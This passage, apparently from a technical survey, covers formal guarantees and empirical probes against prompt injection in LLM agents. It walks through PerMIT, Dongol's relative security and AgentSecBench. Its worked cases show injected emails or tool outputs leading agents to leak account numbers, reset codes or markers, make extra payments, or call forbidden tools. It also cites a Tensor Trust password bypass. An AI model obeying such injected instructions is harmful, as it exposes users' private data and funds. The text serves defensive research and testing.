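PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, tracks the origin of everything in memory. The planning model can read trusted entries, but it sees untrusted ones only as names, much as in FIDES. To use an untrusted value in a sensitive call, the agent must send it through a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the value.

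Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Under the first, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool must be a value the user typed or confirmed, character for character, for that tool.

However, confirmation of a value does not depend on the other arguments in the call. Suppose a doctor confirms the text of Anna Berg's test result for the email tool, so that the assistant can send it to her specialist. A week later, the doctor confirms a laundry supplier's address for the same tool. If the assistant then emails the test result to the supplier, Action Integrity still holds, because the doctor has confirmed both values.

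The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same typed inputs, starting state, random choices and schedule, but possibly different untrusted content. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displays and what the user or verifier decides, and let Beh be the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

if DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

This resembles delimited release, except that the display record replaces the permitted expressions. Untrusted memory can affect the agent only by changing what the gate displays or what someone decides at the gate. If the gate displays the attacker's text and the verifier accepts it, the two records differ and the theorem no longer restricts what the agent does.

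Jiang and colleagues used Lean to check the theorems for a single user's memory. PerMIT also has a shared version, in which later users can skip confirmation once enough others have accepted an entry. The shared version's safety depends on assumptions about how often reviewers recognise poisoned entries.

In tests with Trojan Hippo on four models, no attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions at the gate. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded on any model. Most attacks therefore failed for reasons other than the gate's decisions, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the verifiers would detect a convincing request. Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their text to the verifier.

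### What the theorems assume

All these theorems assume that the labels are correct. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so if the clinic connects a new laboratory database and forgets to label it, the assistant can give test results to callers without violating the theorem. Inferred labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but someone may have shared it with other people.

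The theorems also hold only if the list of channels is complete. FIDES relies on a list of the stored data each tool may read or change. If the booking tool also writes to a log that callers can open, and the list omits the log, the runtime will not label what goes into it. LLMbda's theorems treat every tool and data source as part of the program, so they apply to a real booking system only if it behaves like its description in the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even the retry leak could return if the clinic used an ordinary script to restart the LLMbda interpreter after every blocked run, because the interpreter would not track the script.

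None of the theorems covers an observer who can measure timing. FIDES excludes timing and the length of network packets, LLMbda compares final conversations and results, and PerMIT compares sequences of actions under the same schedule. So the delay that reveals that a patient's file is long wouldn't violate any of them.

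## Proofs that compare an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

A useful agent discloses data by design, so it violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. A release policy can permit the disclosure, but someone has to write one for each task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, writes that such a policy describes what the agent may release, not the leaks that a prompt injection adds. He proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that does the same job but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

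The idea comes from processor security. A processor saves time by guessing which branch a program will take and running ahead. Spectre attacks recover secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave. In *Relative Security*, Dongol, Griffin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program leaks anything under this guessing that it would not leak when run in order. PlanTERS, Dongol's framework for agents, treats an obeyed injection like a wrong guess.

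### The reference agent

The comparison requires a trusted planner that, as in CaMeL, fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted content. A monitor then allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, and its model treats untrusted content only as data. The real agent may also make tool calls in response to instructions in the untrusted content. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which calls they trigger and at which steps the model follows them. An injected call can include anything in the agent's memory.

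Write Sec(r) for the secrets the plan reads during run r, Act(r) for the untrusted content the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) for what the attacker sees. Two runs r₁ and r₂ of the agent leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The attacker supplied the same content both times and saw different results, so the attacker can tell the two sets of private data apart. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair, the reference has runs v₁ and v₂ that start with the same memories as r₁ and r₂, read the same secrets, and also leak:

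Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁), Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂), Act(v₁) = Act(v₂) and Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂).

The attacker's content in v₁ and v₂ may differ from the content in r₁ and r₂, so a leak counts against the agent only if no email could make the reference reveal the same difference.

### Three pairs of agents

In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the model follows it, the attacker's server receives one address when the number is 1111 and another when it is 2222. The plan never fetches anything, so the reference, which ignores the injected instruction, shows the attacker nothing. The agent is therefore not relatively secure. Fenced Summariser has a monitor that withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email.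 The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing.

In Meeting Reply, Alice wants her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. This agent passes because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the attacker's injection tells it to send that too. This agent fails because the reference agent would not send the code in response to any email. Noninterference would reject both agents, and so would a rule that counted every obeyed injection as a breach.

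With approvals, much depends on what the attacker can see. In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and her approval covers one message. The injected instruction is to send a private note after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it.

| | Note differs from reply | Note is identical to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected message | Monitor denies it | Monitor allows it |
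| Planned message | Monitor allows it | Monitor denies it, as the approval is spent |
| What the attacker receives | The reply | The reply, one step earlier |

An attacker who sees only messages receives the same reply in both cases, so the agent is relatively secure against that attacker. An attacker who also sees the timing learns whether the note matches the reply. The reference agent always sends the reply at its planned step, so the agent is not relatively secure against this second attacker. In a variant called Tool Approval, Alice approves the next message whatever it contains. The injection can then make the agent send the note itself, which leaks the note to both attackers.

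The definition for attackers who see only messages misses some leaks because it compares two runs only if equally many visible calls occur between consecutive reads. For example, an injection could fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. The monitor lets only the newsletter request out, so anyone who sees whether a request went out learns the secret, but the definition never compares these two runs. The definition with timing catches this leak but misses others, because it compares only runs with equal numbers of steps. Per-tier noninterference has no such restriction.

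### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws a fixed set of tools at the first untrusted read. Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- Injections can call only tools in the withdrawn set.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection makes a single call, and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.
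- The attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing, and denied calls have no visible effect.

The theorem covers runs that end. For a service that runs forever, Dongol also assumes that the model cannot go on obeying injections forever.

The proof follows the real agent one step at a time. When the real agent takes a step of the plan, the reference agent takes the same step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies the call without changing anything, and the reference agent waits. Each run of the real agent therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, attacker content and visible messages, so any leak in the real run also appears in the reference run.

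The fence has to come before the first untrusted read because the model may obey an injection at any step after that read. Dongol shows this with plans that include a step withdrawing the send tool. Late Fence reads an email, then a secret, and then withdraws the tool, so an injection in the email can send the secret before the tool is gone. Middle Fence withdraws the tool between reading the email and reading the secret. An injection can no longer send that secret, but it can send data left in memory from an earlier session. Early Fence withdraws the tool before reading the email, so an injection can't send either one.

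The agent becomes vulnerable again if it gets its tools back while the email is still in its context. A long-running agent can regain them safely when it starts a new session with an empty context, but only if nothing untrusted survives the restart. Dongol models the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, in which each new session loads the attacker's stored instruction. The fence stops this attack only if it treats loading the memory as another untrusted read.

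The single-call condition also matters. In Poisoned Variable, the plan sends the attacker's email back to the attacker, so the send tool has to stay available. An injected program makes no call of its own but replaces the stored email with a secret, which the plan then sends to the attacker.

The fence resembles FIDES's trusted-context rule and has a similar cost, because it also blocks the plan's own use of the withdrawn tools.

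### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol wrote the theory and examples in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The development has about 31,600 lines in 89 files. Anthropic's Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. Isabelle cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author intended, so Dongol also reports a comparison of each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version.

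The 25 example agents are small models that each isolate one mechanism. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. These counts do not measure how often defences work. Eight of the ten security results cover only the attack in the example, although the fence theorems extend two of those eight to many other attacks.

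Several verdicts concern defences in common use. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, leaks under every marking scheme because a worst-case model can obey marked text anyway. A limit of one message per run works only if the plan sends its message before reading the email, since otherwise an injection in the email can use that message to send a secret. One agent that labels data in the style of CaMeL leaks through an implicit flow. A model reads both private notes and the attacker's email, and the agent then sends the attacker a public 0 or 1 depending on the model's answer.

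### Turning a disproof into a test

To show that an agent is not relatively secure, Dongol gives two runs that leak and proves that no attacker content makes the reference distinguish the same two secrets. The two runs amount to a test with two secrets, one attacker input and a visible difference to look for:

| Agent | Two secrets | Attacker's input | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Account numbers 1111 and 2222 | Email asking for a fetch | Addresses the agent fetches |
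| Reset Code | Two reset codes | Email asking for the code | Messages the agent sends |
| Call Approval | A note identical to the approved reply and one that differs | Email asking for the note | Time of the reply |

A real model may ignore the email, and the test then finds nothing. That result shows only that this model resisted this wording, whereas the proof assumes the worst possible model.

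A positive result also needs the proof about the reference. If a tester gives Meeting Reply two different calendars and the same injected email, the attacker receives two different messages, just as with Reset Code. Only the comparison with the reference shows that Meeting Reply adds no leak. The proof about the reference is easy for Leaky Summariser because its plan contains no outgoing call, but a plan that answers outsiders requires an argument about every email they might send.

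### What the criterion accepts

Relative security needs no policy for each task because the plan serves as the policy, so its verdict is only as reliable as the plan. If the plan has the assistant read diagnoses to callers, an injection that obtains a diagnosis adds nothing to what the plan already discloses, and the agent passes. A monitor that blocks every call also passes, because it blocks the reference's calls too. The clinic therefore has to check separately that the assistant still does its job. Removing a permission can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the plan includes emailing a secret to the attacker, and an injection also puts the secret in a web request. If the monitor removes the email tool, the agent discloses less than before but fails, because the reference no longer leaks the secret.

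To limit what the plan reveals, Dongol suggests checking delimited release on the reference. If the reference satisfies it, every relatively secure agent does too, because such an agent can leak only what the reference leaks. But this check requires the policy that relative security was meant to avoid.

The criterion can also miss a large increase in what the attacker learns. Suppose the plan accepts one guess at a four-digit code and replies "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. For any two codes, some guess makes the reference reply differently. If the codes are 1234 and 5678, for example, the guess 1234 does so. The injected disclosure therefore counts as an existing leak, although one guess usually rules out only one code in 10,000. Dongol's stricter "uniform" version rejects this agent because it fixes the reference's input before the secrets are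 known. The fence theorem also holds for the uniform version.

A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), found the same weakness in recorded attacks from the online game Tensor Trust. Players write prompts that should let people into an account only if they give its access code. The paper examined 43 accounts that used 36 different codes but all admitted anyone who typed "[correct password]". It then modelled what would happen if each account held a private record. Relative security permits the disclosure of all 43 records. A stronger property, relative robustness, rules it out because no single input obtains them all from the reference.

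The follow-up also covers injections that cause harm without revealing anything. In one AgentDojo task, a bill tells the agent to make an extra payment to the attacker. The payment discloses nothing new, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol therefore defines relative integrity, which requires that the reference could produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions. The reference pays only once, so the agent lacks relative integrity. A fence around the payment tool would prevent the extra payment but also block the legitimate one. A list of approved payees would allow the legitimate payment, but an injection could still make the agent pay an approved payee twice.

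Many agents fall outside the framework. If the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, there is no fixed plan and hence no reference to compare the agent with. PlanTERS also excludes tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and models that use a secret to decide whether to follow an injected instruction. An email that says "if the patient has diabetes, send a greeting" could cause a model to do this.

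Dongol's framework gives no probabilistic guarantees either. It can treat a random model as a collection of fixed behaviours only if the model's random choices do not depend on the secrets, a condition that language models usually fail. It also cannot express a tolerance like the δ in approximate per-tier noninterference.

### When an intransitive policy is better

An intransitive policy is the better choice when some information must never reach a recipient, whatever the plan. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) gives the example of a government agency that may publish some information about its ordinary staff but nothing about its covert employees. Every release goes through one trusted component, which filters out anything that depends on what the covert employees do. The clinic could let its redactor release general appointments but nothing from psychiatry.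 If a planner wrote a plan that read psychiatric appointments to callers, the policy and filter would rule it out. The plan would still satisfy relative security, because the reference would read out the same appointments. Dongol acknowledges that policies that forbid a flow outright give a stronger guarantee.

An intransitive policy also suits a clinic that wants one component to review every release. Relative security compares which secrets the attacker can distinguish, not how they get out. In Dongol's Status Page example, the plan posts a secret report on a public page when it receives an empty email, and an injection makes the agent send the report directly to the attacker. The agent satisfies relative security because the attacker could have read the report on the page. Similarly, an injection could make the clinic's assistant send an appointment time without using the redactor, and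 the assistant would still pass if the attacker could have obtained that time by asking an ordinary question. Under ipurge, it would fail if it sent the time before the redactor had acted.

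## How to build a paired-run probe

A paired-run probe runs an agent many times with each of two secrets, keeps everything else the same, and measures how well an observer could tell from the outputs which secret the agent had. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or the code around it, so a clinic can probe an assistant it has bought. A probe can also find leaks that a proof's assumptions rule out, such as a leak through a database that nobody labelled.

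The idea comes from self-composition, a technique that Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk described in 2004. To check a deterministic program, one writes a second copy with every variable renamed, gives both copies the same public input but separate secrets, and adds a line that fails if their public outputs differ. For a program that sets a public variable to 1 when a secret number is odd, the result is:

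1. `low1 = 0; if odd(secret1): low1 = 1`
2. `low2 = 0; if odd(secret2): low2 = 1`
3. `assert low1 == low2`

The assertion on the last line fails for the secrets 3 and 4, which proves a leak. Ordinary program verifiers can search for failed assertions, so they can find such a pair without special support for secrecy.

No verifier can search a language model in this way, and the model's replies may differ even when the secrets are identical. The tester therefore has to run both copies of the agent many times and compare how often each output occurs.

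### Choosing the observer, the secrets and the requests

The tester starts by listing everything the observer sees and making sure the test records it. A checklist based on the attackers in Dongol's framework would include the contents and order of messages, the time of each step, and any requests that the monitor refuses. For the clinic's callers, that means the text of the reply, the delay and any refusal. Web searches belong on the list too if the search company counts as a Public observer.

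The next step is to choose two secrets that agree on everything the policy releases, as in delimited release. Alpay and Alpay build the same condition into their definition of noninterference for agents. At the clinic, the secrets must agree on the appointment time. Suppose a caller asks "When is my visit, and what should I bring?", and the tester prepares two versions of the caller's file:

- File A: Tuesday at 10:00, diabetes
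- File B: Tuesday at 10:00, sprained ankle

Both runs use the same appointment time, because different times would produce different replies even from a secure assistant. The caller's name, phone number and question also stay the same. The two diagnoses differ in length as well as meaning, and a longer file may slow down the reply. If callers can measure that delay, it is a leak, so the tester should keep the length difference in this pair. A second pair with equally long diagnoses can show whether length or meaning causes the delay.

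Nobody can try every pair, so it makes sense to begin with secrets that would give a helpful assistant a reason to act differently, such as an illness that requires fasting before a test or the existence of a psychiatric file. Some pairs should differ in several secrets at once, since a leak may depend on a combination.

The tester should keep the results of ordinary and adversarial requests separate. Ordinary requests, ideally a random sample of the clinic's past calls, show how often normal use leaks something. Adversarial requests, such as leading questions or letters with hidden instructions, show what someone can get by trying. Averaging the two is misleading. If one attack always works and the other 99 requests are harmless, the average leak is 1%, but the attacker will use the attack that works.

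When a tester tries many attacks, some will seem to work by chance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attack wordings, with 100 runs for each file, and none of the wordings has any effect. The wording that looks most successful will still seem to change the rate of some common reply by more than 0.2. The tester therefore has to repeat the attacks that looked best on fresh runs before reporting a leak.

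### Keeping everything else the same

An arm of the test is the set of runs that use one secret. Suppose the tester runs all of arm A on Monday and all of arm B on Tuesday. The assistant says "your visit is tomorrow" in one arm and "your visit is today" in the other, and the probe reports a leak that does not exist. Setting the assistant's clock to the same time in every run fixes this problem, but randomising the order also protects against changes the tester cannot see, such as an update to the model. The tester can schedule the runs in pairs and toss a coin to decide which file goes first. Run order has confounded one study of multi-agent systems.

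Every run should also start in a new session with the same initial memory. Otherwise earlier runs can affect later ones. To find leaks through memory, the tester has to treat a series of sessions as one run.

Even details that seem irrelevant can change the result. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied this in benchmarks that record a verdict for each test case, namely whether an attack succeeded. They define a property called decision noninterference. Write y(c, n) for the verdict on case c when the irrelevant details have the values n. The property requires that

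y(c, n) and y(c, n′) have the same distribution, for every case c and all values n and n′.

These details include the order in which the agent sees its tools and the hash seed, which affects how Python orders some collections. This is an integrity property in which the details are the untrusted input and the verdict is the output to protect.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven agents on the 400 prompt-injection cases of Agent Security Bench. Two runs with the same seed on the same server always gave the same verdicts. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of the verdicts for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. That agent's overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

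The seed mattered because it determined the order of the tools. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the verdict never changed. Sorting the tools by name made the results repeatable but introduced a bias. The attackers' tools all had names that began with a capital letter, which put them at the top of the sorted list, and Llama-3.1-8B tended to call tools near the top. Attacks on it succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the sorted list and 29.5% with the list reversed.

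At the clinic, a tester who used one tool order for file A and another for file B could mistake the effect of the order for a leak. Using a single order for both files avoids this mistake but misses any leak that appears only under other orders. Bounite and Iklassov therefore draw several random orders and run both files under each one. With eight orders, the tester gets eight differences between file A and file B. If the file has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so all eight have the same sign less than 1% of the time.

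The tester should not hold a detail constant across the two runs if it depends on the secret in the real system. If the clinic's assistant loads an extra tool for diabetic patients, the diagnosis affects the reply partly through the changed tool list.

The tester should decide how to count failed runs before the test starts. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected every request, and the benchmark reported that no attacks had succeeded. Counting rejected runs as clean in a leak probe would be the same mistake. A run that fails because of the test equipment should count as inconclusive, but a refusal or crash that the caller would see is an output. The tester should also report the share of inconclusive runs in each arm, because if runs fail more often with file A, the failures may depend on the diagnosis.

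### The noise floor

The tester also repeats runs on identical inputs to measure how much the results vary when the secret stays the same. Bounite and Iklassov found no variation on their own servers, which they had configured to be deterministic, but when they used commercial services, identical reruns changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

When replies vary at random, comparing how often a reply occurs with each secret is a better way to detect a leak than counting how often two runs disagree. Suppose a reply occurs with probability 0.50 with one secret and 0.60 with the other. Two runs with different secrets will disagree half the time on whether it occurs, but so will two runs with the first secret. In general, if the probabilities are p and q, the disagreement rate for different secrets exceeds the average rate for the same secret by only (p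 − q)², which is 0.01 in this example. The reply's frequency differs by 0.10, which is much easier to detect.

The noise floor should cover the whole procedure, including the scoring. The tester can use file A in both arms, label half the runs "B", and analyse the data as if there were two secrets. If the analysis separates the two groups more often than expected by chance, something other than the secret differs between the arms, or there is a mistake in the scoring.

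### Training a distinguisher

A tester can use a trained classifier to look for any difference between the two sets of replies. Counting one particular reply, such as "just your insurance card", could miss an effect of the diagnosis on some other part of the text. Suppose the tester collects 400 replies for each of the two files, trains a classifier on half of the 800, and uses it to predict which file each of the other 400 came from.

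If the guesser is right 240 times out of 400, its accuracy is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 65%. The best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance, so the lower bound of 55% implies that TV is at least about 0.10. If there were no leak, accuracy would usually fall between 45% and 55%.

The tester must train the classifier on one set of replies and score it on another. If every reply is worded differently, a classifier can memorise which reply came from which file and score 100% on its training data, even if the assistant leaks nothing. For the same reason, all replies from a session should go in the same set. A tester who tries several classifiers should also choose among them using only the training data.

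A language model can serve as the distinguisher, but it may be sensitive to how the tester presents the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models to judge 98 proposed tool calls, presenting the same evidence in different orders. Six models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls, and the most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. A tester who shows a model several replies at once should therefore shuffle them.

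Tools for estimating leaks long predate research on language-model agents. *A tool for estimating information leakage* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2013) presents leakiEst, which estimates a leak from recorded secrets and outputs and tests whether the result is consistent with zero. Chothia and colleagues used it on electronic passports and the anonymity network Tor, and extended it to continuous outputs such as reply times. *LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) describes a later tool that automates the runs for Java programs. The analyst marks the secret and observable values in the code, and LeakWatch runs the program repeatedly and counts how often each combination occurs.

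LeakWatch corrects for a bias that can also affect agent probes. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the estimated leak is usually above zero even when nothing leaks. LeakWatch measures mutual information, the average amount of information that the output gives about the secret. After n runs without any leak, the estimate averages about

(number of secrets − 1) × (number of outputs − 1) / 2n.

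This formula uses natural logarithms, so with two secrets, 1,000 possible replies and 10,000 runs, it gives 0.05 nats, or about 0.07 bits. LeakWatch reports a leak only if the estimate is larger than chance would normally produce.

Estimating a leak by counting how often each secret occurs with each output takes many more runs than there are secret-output pairs. This is impractical for an agent that writes free text, because almost every reply is new. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) instead estimates the leak from a classifier's error rate. It uses that rate to estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any guesser could achieve. For two equally likely secrets, the Bayes risk is ½ − ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between their output distributions.

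A nearest-neighbour classifier can make a useful guess about an output it has never seen by finding the most similar output in the training data. In one simulated system, where similar outputs tended to come from the same secret, this method needed 333 examples for an accurate estimate, while counting needed 35,016. In another system, which Cherubin and colleagues designed to make similarity misleading, the nearest-neighbour method needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. Their other tests used data such as locations and timings, so they do not show how well the method works on text.

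With unlimited data, some of these methods are certain to reach the Bayes risk. But Cherubin and colleagues point out that with limited data, no method's accuracy can be guaranteed on every system, so they recommend trying several. A classifier that does significantly better than chance on new data shows that the arms differ, but a score of 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

### How many runs are enough

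The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose an output occurs with probability p in one arm and q in the other. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs in each arm. Telling 0.60 from 0.50 takes about 390 runs per arm, and telling 0.51 from 0.50 takes about 39,000. An attacker who already knows both probabilities may need far fewer: with 0.60 and 0.50, 100 calls were enough for 84% accuracy.

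If 390 runs per arm show no significant difference, there may still be one. A true difference of 0.05 would escape notice about 70% of the time. To claim that the difference is small, the tester needs an upper bound. Ahmadian and Torfah use Hoeffding's inequality, by which

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

runs estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event to within ε, with at most a chance α of being further off. To estimate the difference between two arms to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the tester can allow each arm an error of 0.025 and a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. This takes about 3,500 runs per arm, and it bounds the difference for only one event, such as the assistant mentioning fasting.

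Some violations are visible in a single run, such as when the assistant repeats a marker that the tester planted in the patient's file. If the marker never appears in 300 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If the requests were a random sample of the clinic's calls, the bound applies to such calls, but at 200 calls a day, a 1% rate would still mean about two violations a day. If all 300 runs used the same question, the bound applies only to that question.

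The runs also have to be independent. When Bounite and Iklassov used one hash seed for a whole benchmark run, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. Giving each case its own random tool order brought the ratio down to 0.9.

False alarms accumulate across tiers and pairs. Testing 50 pairs for both the Public and the Staff observer takes 100 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about five will show a leak even if there is none. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each must have a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%. Telling 0.60 from 0.50 then takes about 920 runs per arm instead of 390. The bounds need the same correction. For 95% confidence that all 100 violation rates are below 1%, each test needs about 760 clean runs instead of 300.

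Bounite and Iklassov use Holm's correction, which gives the same protection against false alarms and can detect more leaks. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no leak.)

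Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant also produces extra false alarms. Sequential probability ratio tests avoid this by using thresholds that account for repeated checks. They can stop early when the evidence is clear, and Ahmadian and Torfah report that these tests generally need fewer samples than methods based on Hoeffding's inequality.

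All these calculations cover only inputs the tester chose. Ahmadian and Torfah's tool, SVHyper, also estimates the worst case over all inputs. It samples inputs, keeps the highest results, and extrapolates from them to a maximum. For a simulated password system, it needed 17 to 37 million samples to reach a tolerance of 0.02. At ten seconds per agent run, 17 million runs would take more than five years on one machine.

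Extrapolation is also risky for prompt injection, because one unusual wording may work even if every similar wording fails. In that case, the highest results in the sample don't indicate the real maximum. Even in simpler systems, SVHyper reported that the property held on some examples where an exact checker found violations, because the violations were rarer than SVHyper's tolerance.

### When a probe finds nothing

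A pass applies only to the secrets, requests, channels and model version tested. It does not establish noninterference, which must hold for every input. The result also depends on the distinguisher, since a better one might have found a difference in the same replies.

A pass is stronger evidence when the secret was no longer in the model's context. Alpay and Alpay check, before the model writes anything, whether the forbidden marker or tool name is still there. If a program has removed the only copy of the diagnosis, the model can reveal it only by guessing. If the diagnosis is still in the context, the pass shows only that the model did not reveal it on these requests, and a differently worded request might succeed. Warnings in the prompt leave the secret in the context, so they never provide the stronger evidence.

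As with relative security, an assistant that does nothing passes, so the tester should also measure how many ordinary requests the assistant completes. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that adds a warning to the agent's task. The defence reduced attacks the most on one agent, and in 69% of the attacks it stopped there, the agent called no tools.

### Tests for the redactor, the attacker and the order of events

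The definitions for declassification and intransitive policies each suggest a paired-run test, but the papers don't provide these tests themselves.

| Question | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does information bypass the redactor? | The redactor's replies | Everything above Public |
| Does the assistant release too much? | The permitted value | The rest of the file |
| Can an attacker cause a release? | The caller's request | The secret and the letter, in four combinations |
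| Does the order of secret events leak? | The events and the releases | The order of two events |

To test for a bypass, the tester records a reply from the redactor, such as "Tuesday at 10:00", and replaces the redactor with a small program that always returns it. The tester then changes the diagnosis, and even the appointment time, in the stored records. Callers are allowed to learn information above Public only through the redactor, whose reply is now fixed, so they must see the same thing in both arms. If the tester moves the appointment to Wednesday and the assistant tells the caller "Wednesday", the assistant has bypassed the redactor.

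This test is stricter than the ipurge definition, which no longer protects a diagnosis if the redactor acts after it. To find a violation of ipurge, the tester has to keep the real redactor and change the records only after the redactor's last action, for instance by moving the visit to another day.

Comparing files A and B with the real redactor in place tests for excess release. If the assistant fails this test but passes the bypass test on the same files, the redactor is probably the source of the leak. The tester can confirm this by comparing the redactor's output in each arm.

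The test for robust declassification turns the four runs in the Anna Berg example into four arms, pairing each of the two possible days for her visit with both the ordinary letter and the letter containing the hidden instruction. If a distinguisher can identify the day only when the letter contains the instruction, the attacker has caused the release. If the day also leaks with the ordinary letter, the formal condition no longer applies, but the tester can still measure whether the instruction increases the leak.

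That comparison needs more data because all four arms contribute noise. Suppose a reply occurs about half the time in three of the arms, and the hostile letter raises its probability by 0.10 for one of the two days. Detecting this takes about 780 runs in each arm, or roughly 3,100 in total. A two-arm comparison needs 780 in total.

To test whether the order of events leaks, the tester reverses the order in which cardiology and psychiatry make their bookings but keeps the two releases in the same order. The two departments have separate redactors. If the caller sees the visits listed in a different order, the assistant violates ta-security.

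The redactors' replies must be identical in both arms. If they include when each booking was made, a caller can work out the order of the bookings from the two permitted releases, and the clinic has to decide whether its policy allows that. The test also does not apply to two departments that share a redactor.

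## What probes of language-model agents have found

AgentSecBench, the set of tests by Alpay and Alpay, searches an agent's output for planted markers. Its definition of noninterference allows for permitted leakage. Let L(o) be whatever the policy lets the agent use from an untrusted text o, and let Bad be the event that the output breaks a stated rule, for instance by containing the marker. For any attacker's text o and harmless text o₀, the definition requires that

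if L(o) = L(o₀), then |P(Bad | o) − P(Bad | o₀)| ≤ ε.

This resembles delimited release but covers only one yes-or-no event. If the clinic's rule forbids only releasing Anna Berg's record number, an assistant can follow it and still describe her illness.

### Resisting a marker and removing it

AgentSecBench has three games. In the document game, the agent must summarise a text that ends with an instruction to print a marker. In the record game, the agent answers a question about one customer, but its context also includes a comment asking for the marker and another customer's record that contains it. In the tool game, a tool returns an instruction to use a forbidden tool. Every attacked run has a control run with the same request and permitted content, but without the marker or the instruction.

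Alpay and Alpay ran eight tasks per game on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, under six conditions, for a total of 576 runs including controls. The control runs contained no violations. The table gives the number of violations in each set of 16 attacked runs and marks where the defence had removed the marker or the forbidden tool's name before the model wrote anything.

| Defence | Document game | Record game | Tool game |
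|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 (removed in 10 runs) | 2 | 0 (removed in all) |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 | 0 (removed in all) | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tools' names | 0 | 3 | 0 (removed in all) |
| Combination | 0 (removed in all) | 0 (removed in all) | 0 (removed in all) |

A zero in this table can mean either that the model resisted an attack or that the defence left it almost no way to fail. In the document game, the undefended models had the marker in their context in all 16 runs and resisted the order to print it. In the tool game, the defence that removes forbidden names also scored zero, but the model could have chosen the forbidden tool only by inventing its name. Alpay and Alpay call this "closing the channel".

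The document game provides almost no evidence about the defences, since the attack failed without them. Most of LLMbda's attacked runs had the same weakness. A defence can also block one kind of leak but not another. Removing other customers' records stopped every leak in the record game, but all 16 attacks in the tool game still succeeded.

Delimiters, a form of spotlighting, leave the marker in the context, so they cannot close the channel. The models leaked the other customer's marker in 9 of 16 runs with delimiters and 3 of 16 without. If delimiters had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result does not establish that delimiters increase leaks, but it gives no sign that they protect records.

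Alpay and Alpay split the risk of a violation into two parts. If q is the chance that the defence leaves the marker in the context, then

risk = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed,

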